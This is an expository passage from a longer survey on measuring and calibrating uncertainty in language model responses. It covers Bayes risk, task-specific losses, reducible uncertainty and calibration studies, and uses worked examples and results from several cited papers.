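Many systems return a single random sample instead of the best response, which raises their expected loss. For the archivist, this loss is the chance that two random draws from the model differ, $1 - (0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.7$, compared with 0.6 for the best answer. Wang and Holmes point out that this average over pairs is closely related to one of the similarity scores that Lin and colleagues had proposed, and conclude that each way of choosing a response needs its own measure of uncertainty.

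### Variance, entropy and shared meaning as special cases

Several familiar measures of uncertainty are Bayes risks for particular losses. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives short proofs for two of them, following earlier work in statistics.

Suppose the answer is a number $z$ with mean $\mu$, and the loss is the squared error. The expected loss of answering $a$ is:

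$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - z)^2\big] = (a - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

The best answer is the mean, which makes the first term zero and leaves the variance. Unlike entropy, variance depends on how far apart the answers are. If a model dates a bridge to 1931 50% of the time, 1932 30% of the time and 1933 20% of the time, the entropy is 1.49 bits and the variance is 0.61. If the dates are instead 1931, 1951 and 1971, with the same frequencies, the entropy is the same but the variance is 244.

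Entropy follows from a different kind of task, in which the response is a probability $q(y)$ for every possible answer. The loss is $-\ln q(y)$ for the true answer $y$, so it is high when the response gave the true answer a low probability. The expected loss is an entropy, $H(p)$, plus a divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, just as a model's average surprisal on human text is. The best response is $q = p$, which makes the divergence zero, so the expected loss equals the entropy. If the possible answers are meaning classes, this is semantic entropy.

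We can also apply 0–1 loss to meaning classes, which gives a risk of one minus the share of the largest class. For the model that named Canberra with a share of 0.75 and Sydney with 0.25, the risk is 0.25 and semantic entropy is 0.56. Both numbers measure uncertainty about meaning, but they can disagree about which prompt is worse:

| Shares of the meaning classes | Entropy | Risk with 0–1 loss |
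|---|---|---|
| two classes of 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0.50 |
| one class of 0.55 and nine of 0.05 | 2.42 bits | 0.45 |

The prompt in the lower row gives someone who will act on a single answer a slightly better chance of being right, but it makes far more work for someone who has to prepare for every plausible answer. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that people with different decisions to make may need different measures of uncertainty for the same predictions.

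### From text to a task's own answers

Comparing whole texts is awkward and often unnecessary. The answer to "What is the capital of Namibia?" is a city, however the response is worded. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) therefore convert each sampled response into the kind of answer the task calls for. They define a loss between these answers and calculate the best answer and its risk directly.

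| Kind of answer | Loss | Best answer | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 if the labels differ | the most common label | 1 minus its share |
| A set of items | number of items in one set but not the other | every item in at least half of the responses | for each item, the share of responses that include it or the share that omit it, whichever is smaller, added up |
| A graph of stated relations | number of relations in one graph but not the other | every relation in at least half of the responses | the same sum, over relations |
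| An embedding (a vector of length 1) | 1 minus the cosine similarity | the average vector, rescaled to length 1 | 1 minus the length of the average vector |
| A list of probabilities | Kullback–Leibler divergence | the average of the lists | entropy of the average list minus the average entropy of the lists |

The graphs are for summaries and the embeddings are for translations. In a graph, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which is the capital of France" becomes two relations, one between the tower and Paris and one between Paris and France.

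The choice of loss can change which answer is best. Suppose we ask which oceans border the United States, and four of ten responses name only the Pacific, three only the Atlantic, and three both. The table gives the expected loss of each possible answer when we score the whole set as right or wrong, and when we count each ocean wrongly included or left out.

| Answer | Loss on whole sets | Loss per item |
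|---|---|---|
| Pacific | **0.6** | 0.9 |
| Atlantic | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Pacific and Atlantic | 0.7 | **0.7** |
| no ocean | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A loss on whole sets suits a quiz that gives points only for an exact list. The best answer under this loss is "Pacific", the most common complete answer. A loss per item suits an editor who will correct each mistake separately. The best answer then names both oceans, because the Pacific appears in seven of the ten responses and the Atlantic in six. The risk of that answer is 0.3 for the Pacific plus 0.4 for the Atlantic, or 0.7 in total.

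The best answer need not be one that the model gave. If three responses name the Pacific, the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean, no ocean appears in half of them, so the best answer is an empty set. Tomov and colleagues describe this as a way to abstain. The empty answer depends on treating a missing ocean as no worse than a wrong one. If a missing ocean were three times as bad, the best answer would include any ocean with a probability above 0.25, so it would list all three.

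When a question has several right answers, we can ask the model how probable each one is instead of asking for a single answer. If we do this for the components of the fire triangle and the model responds "heat, fuel and oxygen, a third each" every time, the risk is zero because the responses agree. If half of the responses to a question about tomorrow's weather give rain a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the risk is 0.19. If every response gives 0.5, the risk is zero, although the weather is no easier to predict. The risk measures the model's uncertainty about the probabilities, but not the uncertainty that the probabilities express.

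### Why a high risk is a warning but a low one guarantees nothing

Tomov and colleagues prove a simple result about these scores. Let $y^*$ be the true answer and $d$ the loss. The Bayes risk is the smallest expected loss of any answer, and the true answer is one of the answers we could have chosen, so:

$$\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\big[d(a, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\big[d(y^*, y)\big]$$

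The right-hand side is the average distance between the truth and the model's responses. We cannot calculate it without knowing the truth, but it is at least as large as the Bayes risk. In the ocean example, the truth also includes the Arctic, which none of the ten responses mentioned. The responses average 1.7 item-level mistakes when compared with the full list, above the Bayes risk of 0.7.

A high risk therefore means that the model's responses are, on average, far from the truth, but the chosen answer can still be correct. The archivist's best answer, "9 November 1989", is correct despite its risk of 0.6.

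A low risk does not show that the model's answers are close to the truth, because the inequality puts no upper limit on the right-hand side. For the model that always answers "Sydney", the Bayes risk with 0–1 loss is 0, while the average distance from the truth is 1. Bayes risk is therefore no better than semantic entropy at detecting consistent mistakes.

### How well risk predicts quality

Tomov and colleagues tested this approach on Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion), drawing twenty samples per prompt. They represented each TriviaQA answer as a single label, each MAQA answer as a set of labels, each news summary as a graph, and each Finnish-to-English translation as an embedding. In a second test on MAQA, the models gave probabilities for several answers, and the researchers compared these with frequencies they had earlier counted in Wikipedia.

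CoCoA (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025), one of the rival measures, multiplies the negative log-probability of a response by the response's average dissimilarity to the other samples. The average dissimilarity is an expected loss, with dissimilarity as the loss, but the product is a heuristic and is not derived from a loss function of its own.

The table shows how often each measure correctly ranked two answers by their loss on the task, averaged over the four models. Random guessing would give 0.5.

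| Kind of answer | Bayes risk | Entropy over the same answers | Semantic entropy | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Set | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Graph | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Embedding | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Probabilities | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Bayes risk was best or tied for best on everything except single labels. But for sets it was hardly better than entropy over the same sets, so most of its lead over semantic entropy came from extracting the answers rather than from the loss. The loss mattered more for summaries. For almost any article, twenty summaries probably produce twenty different graphs, so entropy would be nearly constant across articles, while the Bayes risk would still reflect how many relations the summaries disagree on.

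Some of that advantage may be due to length, since a longer summary has more relations to dispute and more to get wrong, but length cannot easily explain all of it. When the researchers measured quality with AlignScore, which compares facts without counting relations, Bayes risk averaged 0.59 and entropy over graphs 0.52. A score of 0.59 would still be little help to an editor deciding which summaries to check.

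On TriviaQA, CoCoA was ahead for three of the four models, and the probability of the response alone averaged 0.78. Token probabilities seem to contain information that twenty samples don't. If a model gives an answer 97 per cent of the time, there is a better than even chance that all twenty samples will agree, and they would then look the same as samples from a model that always gives that answer. Wang and Holmes had conceded that a Bayes risk might not beat such heuristics in practice, especially for a badly calibrated model.

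Calculating the best answer also improved accuracy on some tasks. For Gemma 3 4B on MAQA, the number of wrong or missing items, divided by the size of the true set, was 0.73 for the calculated answer, 0.84 for the best of the twenty samples and 0.89 for beam search, a standard method that looks for a highly probable response. On TriviaQA, the calculated answer was no better than beam search. The gains were largest where the samples varied most, as expected, because there is nothing to combine when all the samples agree.

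In a further test with Qwen 2.5 72B, Bayes risk was again the best measure for sets and graphs, but other measures did better on trivia and translation.

It is also unclear whether the score should describe only the chosen response. Vashurin and colleagues found that a response's dissimilarity to the samples was a better guide than the average dissimilarity over all pairs. When Daheim and colleagues used expected utility to decide which translations to reject, the average over all outputs did slightly better than the chosen output's score. They used a small translation model trained from scratch, so the two results are hard to compare.

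### Uncertainty that more information would reduce

A sentence may have a high risk because it has many good translations, or because the model doesn't know the language well. We therefore can't tell from a high risk alone whether more information would help. Wang and Holmes proposed a way to distinguish these two causes when a prompt contains worked examples, such as English sentences with their Tamil translations.

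Their method has the model invent further examples, $E$, and measures how much these would reduce the risk:

$$\min_{y'} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid E}\big[r(y', y)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[\min_{y'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \mid E}\big[r(y', y)\big]\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the lowest expected loss if we must choose a response before seeing the extra examples. The right-hand term is the average lowest expected loss if we can choose after seeing them. More information before choosing cannot raise the expected loss, so the difference is never negative.

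Tamil has a formal and an informal word for "you". Suppose a model uses each half the time, and the loss is 1 for the wrong word. The total risk is 0.5. If each invented set of examples uses only one form, and the model then follows it, the risk after seeing the examples is 0, so all of the original risk is reducible. If the model still uses each form half the time after every set, the risk stays at 0.5 and none of it is reducible.

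With the logarithmic loss and an idealised Bayesian model, the measure becomes the mutual information that textbooks use for epistemic uncertainty. Unlike the textbook formula, the measure needs only text samples from a single model and counts only the differences that matter to the task.

In 2024, Wang and Holmes tested it on translation from English into Tamil and Kurdish with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model first translated 500 sentences per language with four examples in the prompt. The researchers then had to choose some of these sentences for the model to retranslate with 128 examples, which gives better results but costs more. They measured utility with chrF, which scores how many short sequences of characters and words two translations share.

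A language model wrote variations on each English sentence, and the model under test translated them to produce the invented examples. For each original sentence, the researchers sampled five sets of four such examples, then sampled eight new translations of the sentence with each set.

For the two GPT models, sending the sentences with the most reducible uncertainty improved the translations significantly more than sending sentences at random. Choosing sentences by total Bayes risk did not always beat random choice. This makes sense because chrF penalises differences in wording, and a good translation can still be worded in several ways however many extra examples the model gets. Reducible uncertainty also beat total risk in more than 75 per cent of resampled test sets for every combination of model and language except Gemini in Kurdish.

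This supports the idea that the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses, though only for one task and older models. The measure also required about 60 generated translations per sentence. It would make more sense where the missing information is harder to get than the extra computation. Wang and Holmes suggest using the measure to decide when to ask the user a clarifying question, with invented user replies in place of the invented examples.

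### Who supplies the loss?

Defining uncertainty as expected loss requires someone to specify how bad each mistake is. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that anyone with consistent preferences has a loss in principle, but that it can be hard to know in practice. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, add that a response is optimal only for the utility used to select it. For example, a translation system that maximises chrF may score higher on that metric without producing translations that people prefer.

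Wang and Holmes reply that many tasks already have an evaluation score, and that a language model can supply one for the rest if given instructions or examples. In their question-answering tests, GPT-4o mini rated how consistent two answers were. Using a model to score answers makes the method easy to apply, but the purpose then depends on the wording of a prompt, as it does for a language model judge.

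Using a standard measure still commits us to a loss. Semantic entropy, for example, corresponds to a logarithmic loss over meaning classes, even if nobody chose that loss for the task. This loss is probably wrong for most users, because few of them want a probability for every possible answer.

Stating the loss also helps the archivist decide whether to check a date. If printing a wrong date would cost 50 pounds and checking it costs 5, a risk of 0.6 means an expected loss of 30 pounds, so the date is worth checking. The archivist could not make that decision from an entropy of 1.85 bits alone. However, the calculation is only as good as the model's probabilities, and the developer has to know what the answer will be used for.

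### When similarity is a poor measure of loss

Researchers often use a ready-made similarity score as the utility, which assumes that responses closer to the truth are more useful. Suppose a model gives nine as the only bus's departure time in half of its responses and eleven in the other half. If the loss is squared error, the best answer is ten, even though no bus leaves then.

If a traveller instead loses 1 for each hour of waiting and 10 for missing the bus, the expected loss is 1 for "nine", 5.5 for "ten" and 5 for "eleven", so the traveller should go at nine. Most similarity scores can't capture this difference between waiting and missing the bus, because they treat an answer that is two hours early the same as one that is two hours late.

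*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks a support model for either a list of steps or an email requesting a replacement, and tells it to pick one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with a common similarity score chose a response that offered a few steps and a line for an email. That response breaks the instruction, but its average similarity is high because it resembles both kinds of answer.

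To find out how common this is, they had OLMo 2 13B write 25 responses in each of several forms to 3,000 prompts. Some prompts called for a sentence, a paragraph, a list or a table, and others for different emotions or conversational aims. They then checked whether the chosen response was also the best among responses of its own form, which it was in 36 per cent of cases when they measured similarity with BERTScore and 48 per cent with BLEURT.

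This test assumes that a speaker first settles on a form and then looks for the best way to carry it out. Eikema and colleagues accept that a compromise such as "it could be either A or B" is sometimes appropriate. Whether it's appropriate depends on the loss, which a similarity score doesn't show.

They tried three remedies: ignoring comparisons between very dissimilar responses, choosing only from the largest group of responses with the same form, and giving more weight to comparisons between responses of similar form. The last two raised the share of best-of-form choices to between 74 and 78 per cent. The benefits on ordinary instructions were uneven. On the single-turn questions of MT-Bench, ignoring dissimilar responses raised OLMo's win rate against GPT-4o from 76 to 90 per cent, as judged by a small language model. MT-Bench has only 80 such questions, so the difference is about 11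 answers. In longer conversations, the same remedy lowered the win rate slightly.

These experiments concern the choice of response. Eikema and colleagues did not test whether a better loss also made the risk a better measure of uncertainty. The choice of loss should matter for measuring uncertainty too, because the compromise's high average similarity would make the model look more certain than it does to a customer who wants one or the other.

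### Prompts without one true response

The formulas compare each candidate with a true response, but some prompts have no single true response. Suppose a model is asked to name a country that borders Germany and gives each of the nine correct answers equally often. Under 0–1 loss the risk is 8/9, although every response is right. We could set the loss between any two of the nine to zero, but the loss would then have to distinguish correct answers such as "Poland" from wrong ones such as "Spain", which requires a judge who knows the correct answers, as in PROBAR.

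Tomov and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the full set of right answers, or a distribution over them, as the single true response. This works if the task has such a set or distribution and the model can state it when asked.

Daheim and Gurevych go further and stop comparing responses with each other. They score each response against an unknown state of the task, $\omega$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y'} \sum_{\omega} p(\omega \mid x)\, u(y', \omega)$$

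Their two applications are tutoring, where $\omega$ is a teaching strategy, and reviews of scientific papers, where $\omega$ is the score a reviewer would give. A tutor's reply has high utility if it is sound teaching and fits the strategies that are probably appropriate.

Defining uncertainty as expected loss also solves the case of the Italian newspaper. Suppose the probability is 0.8 that both the station and the palace sell it, 0.1 that only the station does, and 0.1 that only the palace does. The answer "the station" is wrong only if the palace alone sells the paper, so its expected loss is 0.1, even though the model names each place half the time.

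Daheim and Gurevych tested the method on reviews by Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Mistral 3.2 24B, and on a 7-billion-parameter tutoring model. The method could improve the utility of the responses. A more cautious rule, based on the worst plausible state, sometimes made them worse by favouring generic text.

Defining uncertainty as expected loss requires a list of possible states and a probability for each. For a short story request, the unknown state might be the reader's taste. A model's distribution over stories isn't a distribution over tastes, so ten sampled stories about dragons don't show that the reader likes dragons. Scoring responses against states clarifies what we would need to know for such prompts, but we would still have to learn it some other way.

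### When the model is wrong

A Bayes risk treats the model's distribution as the best available information about the truth, so an action can be optimal for beliefs that do not match reality, as Bickford Smith and colleagues note. Daheim and Gurevych found an example of overconfidence in their own work, where Qwen3 14B gave one review score a probability close to 1 and the others close to 0, although reviewers often disagree.

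Reducible uncertainty has the same weakness, because the model generates the examples itself. A model that always answers "Sydney" will probably keep doing so when given more of its own answers. Its reducible uncertainty is then zero, even though one line from an encyclopaedia could correct the answer.

Daheim and colleagues respond to this by averaging the expected loss over several models. If another model answers "Canberra", the combined risk is no longer zero. They pooled ten translations from each of several models (from among Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B) and chose the best. On German-to-English translation, the BLEU score, which measures word overlap, rose from an average of 24.6 with one model to 26.7 with two and 29.1 with three. The pool also grew from ten translations to thirty, which may account for part of the improvement.

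Averaging over models also improved selective prediction. When samples were drawn at random, expected utility from a single small translation model already helped in deciding whether to accept or reject an output, and averaging over several models helped more. The single model's score failed completely on outputs from beam search, probably because beam search returns a few similar translations that agree with one another whether or not they are right.

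Using several models helps only where their mistakes differ, and Wang and Holmes do not claim to rule out confident mistakes. They propose the Bayes risk for cases where we have no better evidence than the model, and they suggest testing its calibration by comparing it with actual losses on questions with known answers.

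## What does it mean for open-ended answers to be calibrated?

An archivist who decides whether to check a date by multiplying a model's risk by 50 pounds needs that risk to be accurate. The usual test is calibration, which requires that answers with 70 per cent confidence be right 70 per cent of the time. We can't apply this test to free text until someone groups or scores the responses, because until then neither "confidence" nor "right" is defined. In the ten answers about the fall of the Berlin Wall, the most common exact date has a share of 0.4 and the most common year a share of 0.9, and the samples don't determine which share is the model's confidence. Whether an answer is right also depends on who is asking, since "1989" is right for the student but not for the archivist.

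### Calibration for a chosen grouping

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, make this choice part of the definition. A function $B$ assigns every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ to one of a finite set of classes. The probability of class $k$ is the total probability of the responses in it, and $k^*$ is the most probable class:

$$\pi(k \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,B(x,y)=k} p(y \mid x), \qquad k^* = \arg\max_k \pi(k \mid x)$$

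The model's confidence is $\pi(k^* \mid x)$, and it counts as right if the reference answer $y^*$ also falls in class $k^*$. The model is calibrated for $B$ if, at every level of confidence $c$:

$$\Pr\big[B(x, y^*) = k^* \;\big|\; \pi(k^* \mid x) = c\big] = c$$

Suppose we ask a model for the dates of 100 events, and for each event the most common exact date has a share of 0.4 and the most common year has a share of 0.9. The most common date is right for 40 events and the most common year is right for 70.

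| What $B$ distinguishes | Confidence | Share right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dates | 0.4 | 0.4 | calibrated |
| Years | 0.9 | 0.7 | overconfident |
| Nothing (one class for all responses) | 1.0 | 1.0 | calibrated |

The archivist can rely on this model's confidence but the student can't, even though the samples are the same. Merging classes never raises entropy, but it can improve or worsen calibration. The last row shows that treating all answers as equivalent gives perfect calibration.

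The definition covers only the top class, so a calibrated model may still assign poor probabilities to the other classes. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration of the whole distribution too much to expect, because nobody could even estimate it when there are many classes.

Calibration also depends on how the reference answer is chosen. Suppose a model asked for a neighbour of Germany names each of the nine equally often, so its confidence in each is 1/9. If the dataset records one neighbour picked at random, the model's top answer matches it one time in nine, and the model is calibrated. If a judge accepts any neighbour, the top answer is always right, and the same model is severely underconfident.

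### Why predicting tokens might produce it

Training on raw text rewards a model for giving high probability to the next token, not for knowing how often its answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues give a three-step explanation of why calibration over meanings could appear anyway. They prove the first step but only part of the other two.

Suppose a model is wrongly calibrated in a simple way: whenever its top class has a share of 0.7, that class is right 60 per cent of the time. It could improve by multiplying the probability of every response in the top class by about 0.64 and rescaling, which brings the share down to 0.6. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true text. On these questions, the change lowers it on average by:

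$$0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

The relative probabilities of different wordings within the top class stay the same, so nothing offsets this gain. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated for $B$ exactly when the loss can't be reduced by raising or lowering the top class's share by an amount that depends only on that share. This holds for any $B$, whether or not it groups answers by meaning.

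The second step assumes that a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, has already made every improvement that it could easily learn. In a related theorem, Nakkiran and four other researchers had earlier proved, roughly, that training a slightly larger network removes the gains that a small adjustment could bring. This gives the assumption some support but does not establish it for language models trained in practice.

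The argument also requires the adjustment to be easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start making "Paris" answers rarer at the first token. Suppose it starts with "It's" or "The" equally often, and goes on to name Paris 90 per cent of the time after "It's" and 50 per cent after "The". To lower the overall share from 0.7 to 0.6, it should start with "It's" about 45 per cent of the time and also name Paris less often after either opening. To work this out, the model has to estimate, at each point in the text, how likely the response is to end up in the top class. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small circuit can compute the new token probabilities, and they conjecture that training would find this adjustment.

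The account leads to a prediction that researchers can test without knowing the correct answers. A base model should be calibrated for $B$ if the questions resemble its training text and it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among the classes. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the prediction to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions.

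### What instruction tuning and reasoning did

They tested the prediction on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Llama and Phi models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 evaluations. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level). The prompts contained five examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, written reasoning followed by an answer. They sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1. They used Qwen3 14B to extract the answers for sentences and factual questions, and to check which factual answers agreed.

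Base models that answered directly, whether in phrases or in sentences, were nearly always well calibrated. Neither size nor accuracy made much difference. A small model that answers few questions correctly can be calibrated if its samples disagree often enough.

Many instruction-tuned models were not calibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The kind of tuning seems to matter. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version trained to imitate example responses was calibrated about as well as the base model, though not quite the same. A further version, trained to prefer some responses over others, was calibrated much worse. This fits the theory, because imitation uses the same loss as ordinary text prediction and preference training doesn't.

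Reasoning before answering also disrupted calibration on mathematics, but in base models it caused underconfidence. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then right almost every time, although its share is only 0.6. This is consistent with the theory, because a model that has to work through a problem cannot predict its answer in advance. A single attempt still has a 60 per cent chance of being right, so 0.6 is the correct confidence for someone who sees only one attempt.

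To test the mechanism more directly, the team trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the model's own distribution of answers to GSM8K questions. Calibration was worst where the add-ons predicted least accurately, mainly when the model reasoned before answering. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from one model family and one dataset. Most people now use tuned models, often ones that reason, so the result that base models are calibrated doesn't apply to the answers they see.

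### Comparing expected with realised loss

Grouping still forces every answer to be either right or wrong. Wang and Holmes avoid this by using the loss for the task. The Bayes risk $R(x)$ is the loss a model should expect from its best response if its own distribution is accurate, and we can compare it with the loss the response actually incurs against the reference answer. They define a generalised calibration error:

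$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}_s\big|f(s) - s\big|, \qquad f(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(\hat{y}, y^*) \;\big|\; R(x) = s\,\big]$$

Here $f(s)$ is the average realised loss on prompts where the expected loss was $s$. Suppose half of a model's translations have an expected loss of 0.3 and an average realised loss of 0.4, while the other half have an expected loss of 0.6 and an average realised loss of 0.65. The gaps of 0.1 and 0.05 average to an error of 0.075, and the model is overconfident because its losses are higher than expected. Calculating this error requires a similarity score and reference translations, but nobody has to decide which translations are correct.

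With 0–1 loss over classes, this test becomes the one that Nakkiran and colleagues use, so the two definitions agree where both apply.

On translation into Tamil and Kurdish, scored with chrF, Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average error of about 0.30, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were at about 0.1 or below. A right-or-wrong test could have shown this difference only if someone had invented a cut-off for a correct translation.

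Wang and Holmes also took 1,000 questions from each of five question-answering datasets: CoQA, TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA. They used GPT-4o mini's consistency ratings as the utility and tested models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 families. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, with many exceptions.

The expected loss was generally better calibrated than asking a model whether its answer was true or asking it for a probability. TruthfulQA was the exception, which is unsurprising because samples that share a misconception agree with one another. Even on the other datasets, all three measures could be overconfident when they showed little uncertainty.

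### Do the two findings on instruction tuning conflict?

Wang and Holmes found that instruction tuning did little harm to Llama 3.1 70B's calibration except on TruthfulQA, and that it often improved Gemma 2 27B's. Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, state that tuning systematically breaks calibration. Both studies include these two models and TriviaQA, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement, but the studies differ in many other ways.

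| | Nakkiran and colleagues | Wang and Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| Base models compared with tuned versions | many, from four developers | Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B |
| Mathematics problems | two of four datasets | none |
| Form of the response | phrase, sentence or written reasoning | one line, sometimes with several sentences |
| Samples per question | 50 | 10 |
| Response tested | the most common answer | one random response |
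| Comparison rule | same answer or not | a rating of consistency |

The mathematics problems and the written reasoning account for some of the failures that Nakkiran and colleagues report, but their tuned models also tended to be overconfident on factual questions.

The number of samples may explain part of the rest. If the true share of an answer is 0.7, an estimate from ten samples is typically off by about 0.14, and one from 50 samples by about 0.06. This noise tends to make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. It affects a base model with varied answers more than a tuned model that repeats itself, so a test with ten samples could understate how much tuning harms calibration. The consistency rating could also make both versions look overconfident, because two samples from one model may resemble each other in style and detail more than either resembles a short reference answer. Neither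 study tested these explanations.

The claims also disagree less than their wording suggests. Wang and Holmes call the harm small compared with earlier work by Tian and colleagues, in which tuning raised the calibration error of token probabilities by 0.1 to 0.2, but they did not find that it was zero. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training, but it doesn't rule it out. Both sets of results are compatible with the view that tuning often harms calibration, by an amount that depends on the method and the model. To settle how much, someone would have to apply both measures to the same samples.

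A later paper, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), gives some support to the less optimistic view. It compares base and tuned versions of six models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on average and calibration error by 13.1 per cent. Using the chat format that tuned models normally receive raised the error by another 2.7 per cent.

Models can also be trained directly for calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers to each question during training. It rewards a correct answer for agreeing with the others and an incorrect one for disagreeing. This should make agreement a better sign of correctness, but it would also teach the model to settle on one answer when a question has several right ones.

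### Ranking well without being calibrated

Many uncertainty scores cannot be calibrated as they stand. A semantic entropy of 1.2 is not a probability, so there is no share of correct answers that it should match. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, asked for something weaker, which they called rank-calibration: responses with lower uncertainty should be better on average. Let $g(u)$ be the average quality of responses whose uncertainty is $u$. The rank-calibration error is:

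$$\mathrm{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_U\Big|\Pr\big(g(U') \ge g(U)\big) - \Pr\big(U' \le U\big)\Big|$$

Under one definition of calibration, a response's rank by uncertainty, from lowest to highest, should match its rank by expected quality, from best to worst. For example, a response among the 10 per cent with the least uncertainty should also be in the top 10 per cent for expected quality. Quality can be a graded score, so this test needs no cut-off for "correct".

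The next table shows two invented confidence measures, each of which sorts the responses into three groups of equal size.

| Measure | Confidence in each group | Share right in each group | Calibration error | Rank-calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| W | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

V's confidence values are far too high, but they put the groups in the right order. W is nearly calibrated but assigns its highest confidence to the worst responses. Huang and colleagues prove in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that the two errors can vary independently. For any pair of values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence measure has exactly those errors.

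V is easy to repair. If responses are marked only as right or wrong, we can turn a rank-calibrated score into a calibrated probability by relabelling its values without changing their order. For V, we replace 0.9 with 0.6, 0.8 with 0.4 and 0.7 with 0.2. The relabelling needs responses that someone has already marked, and the new values may not be calibrated for other questions.

Real systems show the same gap. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in two ways to state how likely its answers were to be wrong. The first version learned from whether each answer was right, and the second from entropy scores converted into probabilities. On GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, both had an AUROC of 0.67, but the first had a calibration error of 0.33 and the second 0.03. A developer who only wants to discard the least certain tenth of responses could use either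 version, but the archivist who weighs the risk of an error against the cost of checking needs the second.

Rank-calibration error can be zero even when an uncertainty measure is almost useless for choosing which responses to accept. This would happen if the three groups were right 41, 40 and 39 per cent of the time, in the expected order.

Calibration also depends on the data and the quality score. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, its chat version and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the chat version, with ROUGE-L as the quality score and a temperature of 1, response probability had an error of 0.05 on SQuAD, compared with 0.21 for semantic entropy. On NQ-Open, response probability had the higher error, at 0.21 compared with 0.07 for semantic entropy. Some of these figures may reflect ROUGE-L's bias towards short responses rather than quality.

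### Calibration through a reader's decisions

A long text makes many claims, so it has no single top class. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests the probabilities that a reader forms from the text. A person reads a text $z$, later faces a question $x$, and gives a probability $f(x,z)_y$ to each possible answer $y$. The model is calibrated for that reader if these probabilities are calibrated. For example, when a doctor reads a model's notes and gives a diagnosis a probability of 60 per cent, the diagnosis should be right in 60 per cent of such cases. The doctor can then correctly estimate the expected harm of each treatment, even if the model often doesn't know the answer.

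To train a model for this, Band and colleagues first sampled many paragraphs on a topic from Llama 2 7B. Another language model summarised them and turned the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90 per cent of the paragraphs named one band as the answer to a music question, the summary would express about 90 per cent confidence in it. Llama 2 learned to write such summaries directly. The team then improved it by reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of the reader's probability for the true answer as the reward:

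$$\text{reward} = \ln f(x, z)_{y^*}$$

This reward discourages false confidence. Suppose diagnosis A is right in 60 per cent of cases and B in the rest. A text that leads the reader to give A a probability of 0.6 earns an average reward of −0.67, and one that leads the reader to give it 0.9 earns −0.98. Asking people to read every draft would have cost too much, so training used a smaller model in place of human readers.

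Human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts on TriviaQA after reading the trained model's texts than after reading texts from versions of Llama 2 7B trained for factual accuracy. The trained model was also at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the benefit also held for science and medical questions and for biographies of 500 people. GPT-4 had far more factual knowledge, but readers of its texts were no better calibrated.

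Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain in accuracy on biographies came from vaguer claims. "He worked for several racing teams" is easier to get right than a list of the teams, and their test counted each as one correct claim.

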